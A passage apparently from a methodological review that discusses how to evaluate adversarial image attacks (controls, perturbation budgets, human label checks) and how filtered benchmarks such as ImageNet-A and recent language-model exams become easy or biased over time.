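The attacks raise ViT-small's error by 18.5 points compared with clean photographs, but by only 9.2 points compared with random distortions, so about half of the apparent transfer is ordinary damage to the picture. For Kaleidoscope, all of it is ordinary damage, since ViT-small misclassifies 52.0% of the optimised images and 52.3% of the random ones. Experiments on generated images need an equivalent control set, made with the same prompts and sampler but without adversarial guidance.

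Plain PGD transfers poorly, so a comparison should include at least one recent pixel attack designed for transfer, tested at several budgets such as 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255.

Testing at a single perturbation budget can also mislead. Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks seemed to resist a warping attack when the distortions were small, but failed when they were larger. They test a range of sizes, from one that barely affects a model trained against the attack to one where that model's accuracy falls below 25% or the images begin to confuse people. This range is sensible for other attacks too.

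At least one victim model should have had multi-step adversarial training, and the paper should report its white-box accuracy under AutoAttack. Without that figure, readers can't tell a strong defence from the single-step adversarial training that Collins and colleagues probably tested. The victims should also include a standard model with the same architecture and similar training data, to isolate the effect of adversarial training.

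**Human label checks.** People should label a random sample of all the attacked images and a separate sample of the successful ones. Let a be the attack success rate, v the share of all images that are invalid, and w the share of successful images that are invalid. The error rate on valid images is then

a(1 − w) / (1 − v)

For classifier B's generated images in the example, a is 0.5, v is 0.1 and w is 0.2, which gives 44.4%. Measuring w avoids assuming that every invalid image counts as a success.

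Raters also need to label unattacked images for comparison. In a study by Kaufmann and colleagues, four people labelled each image, and the majority was right on 95.4% of clean photographs and 91.2% of attacked ones. The attacks therefore account for about 4 points of the 8.8% error on attacked images. One attack, Glitch, reduced accuracy much more than the others, to 80.2%, and the raters marked 16% of its images as corrupted or ambiguous. Papers should therefore report the label check separately for each attack.

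### How filtered test sets age

The best recent models do about as well as people on ImageNet-A. They make so few errors that mislabeled images and chance can affect their ranking. The dataset can still distinguish between weaker models.

A filtered set also favors models whose errors differ from those of the filter model. Suppose the filter model and two newer classifiers each get 10% of ordinary photographs wrong. One newer classifier has an error consistency κ of 0.6 with the filter model, and the other has 0.2. By the formula relating κ to transfer, e + κ(1 − e), the first will misclassify 64% of a random sample of the filter model's errors and the second 28%. Because both are equally accurate on ordinary photographs, this gap comes entirely from building the test set out of the filter model's errors.

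Filtering with several dissimilar models would reduce this bias. Publishing results on a random sample of the unfiltered pool would help more, because readers could see whether a model is more accurate overall or just makes different mistakes.

Filtered tests of language models have the same problem. The creators of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, tried every candidate question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly (University of Sydney, 2026). This made low initial scores almost inevitable. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 later reached 48.4%.

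### Humanity's First Exam

A newer set became easy for models even faster. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with images. They wrote the questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one model in a small panel got wrong. By November, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the collection ended.

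The high scores probably reflect not only progress but also a much weaker filter than ImageNet-A's. A photograph entered ImageNet-A only if two networks failed on all 20 crops. An initial question for Humanity's First Exam needed only one wrong answer in 20 attempts, four by each of five models. If attempts were independent, a question that every model answered correctly 95% of the time would still pass this filter 64% of the time.

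Kelly and colleagues therefore also measured consistency. They arranged the questions in groups of four close variants and counted a group as solved only if the model answered all four correctly on each of four tries. By this count, the top five models averaged 85.8%. The stricter rule also widens the gap between first and twelfth place, from 6.6 points on single tries to 29.4 points on whole groups. An ordinary image classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so the closest equivalent would be to test it on several crops or several photographs of the same object.

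The models often fail on the same question. In one group of four variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong at least once. The models failed on that variant in 78 of 108 attempts, and on the other three a total of 11 times. No one had optimised the variant against any of these models, so this is the kind of shared error found in ImageNet-A, although most of the pictures in the new set come from an image generator.

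Keeping only failures also raised the share of faulty questions, just as it raises the share of mislabelled photographs. At least three of four people solved the initial question in 251 of the 315 candidate groups. A further review removed 115 of those for reasons such as ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers or variants that changed the task. People answered the remaining initial questions correctly 90.8% of the time.

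Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of the questions private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. They also recommend adding new questions continually, because even private ones can become too easy as models improve.
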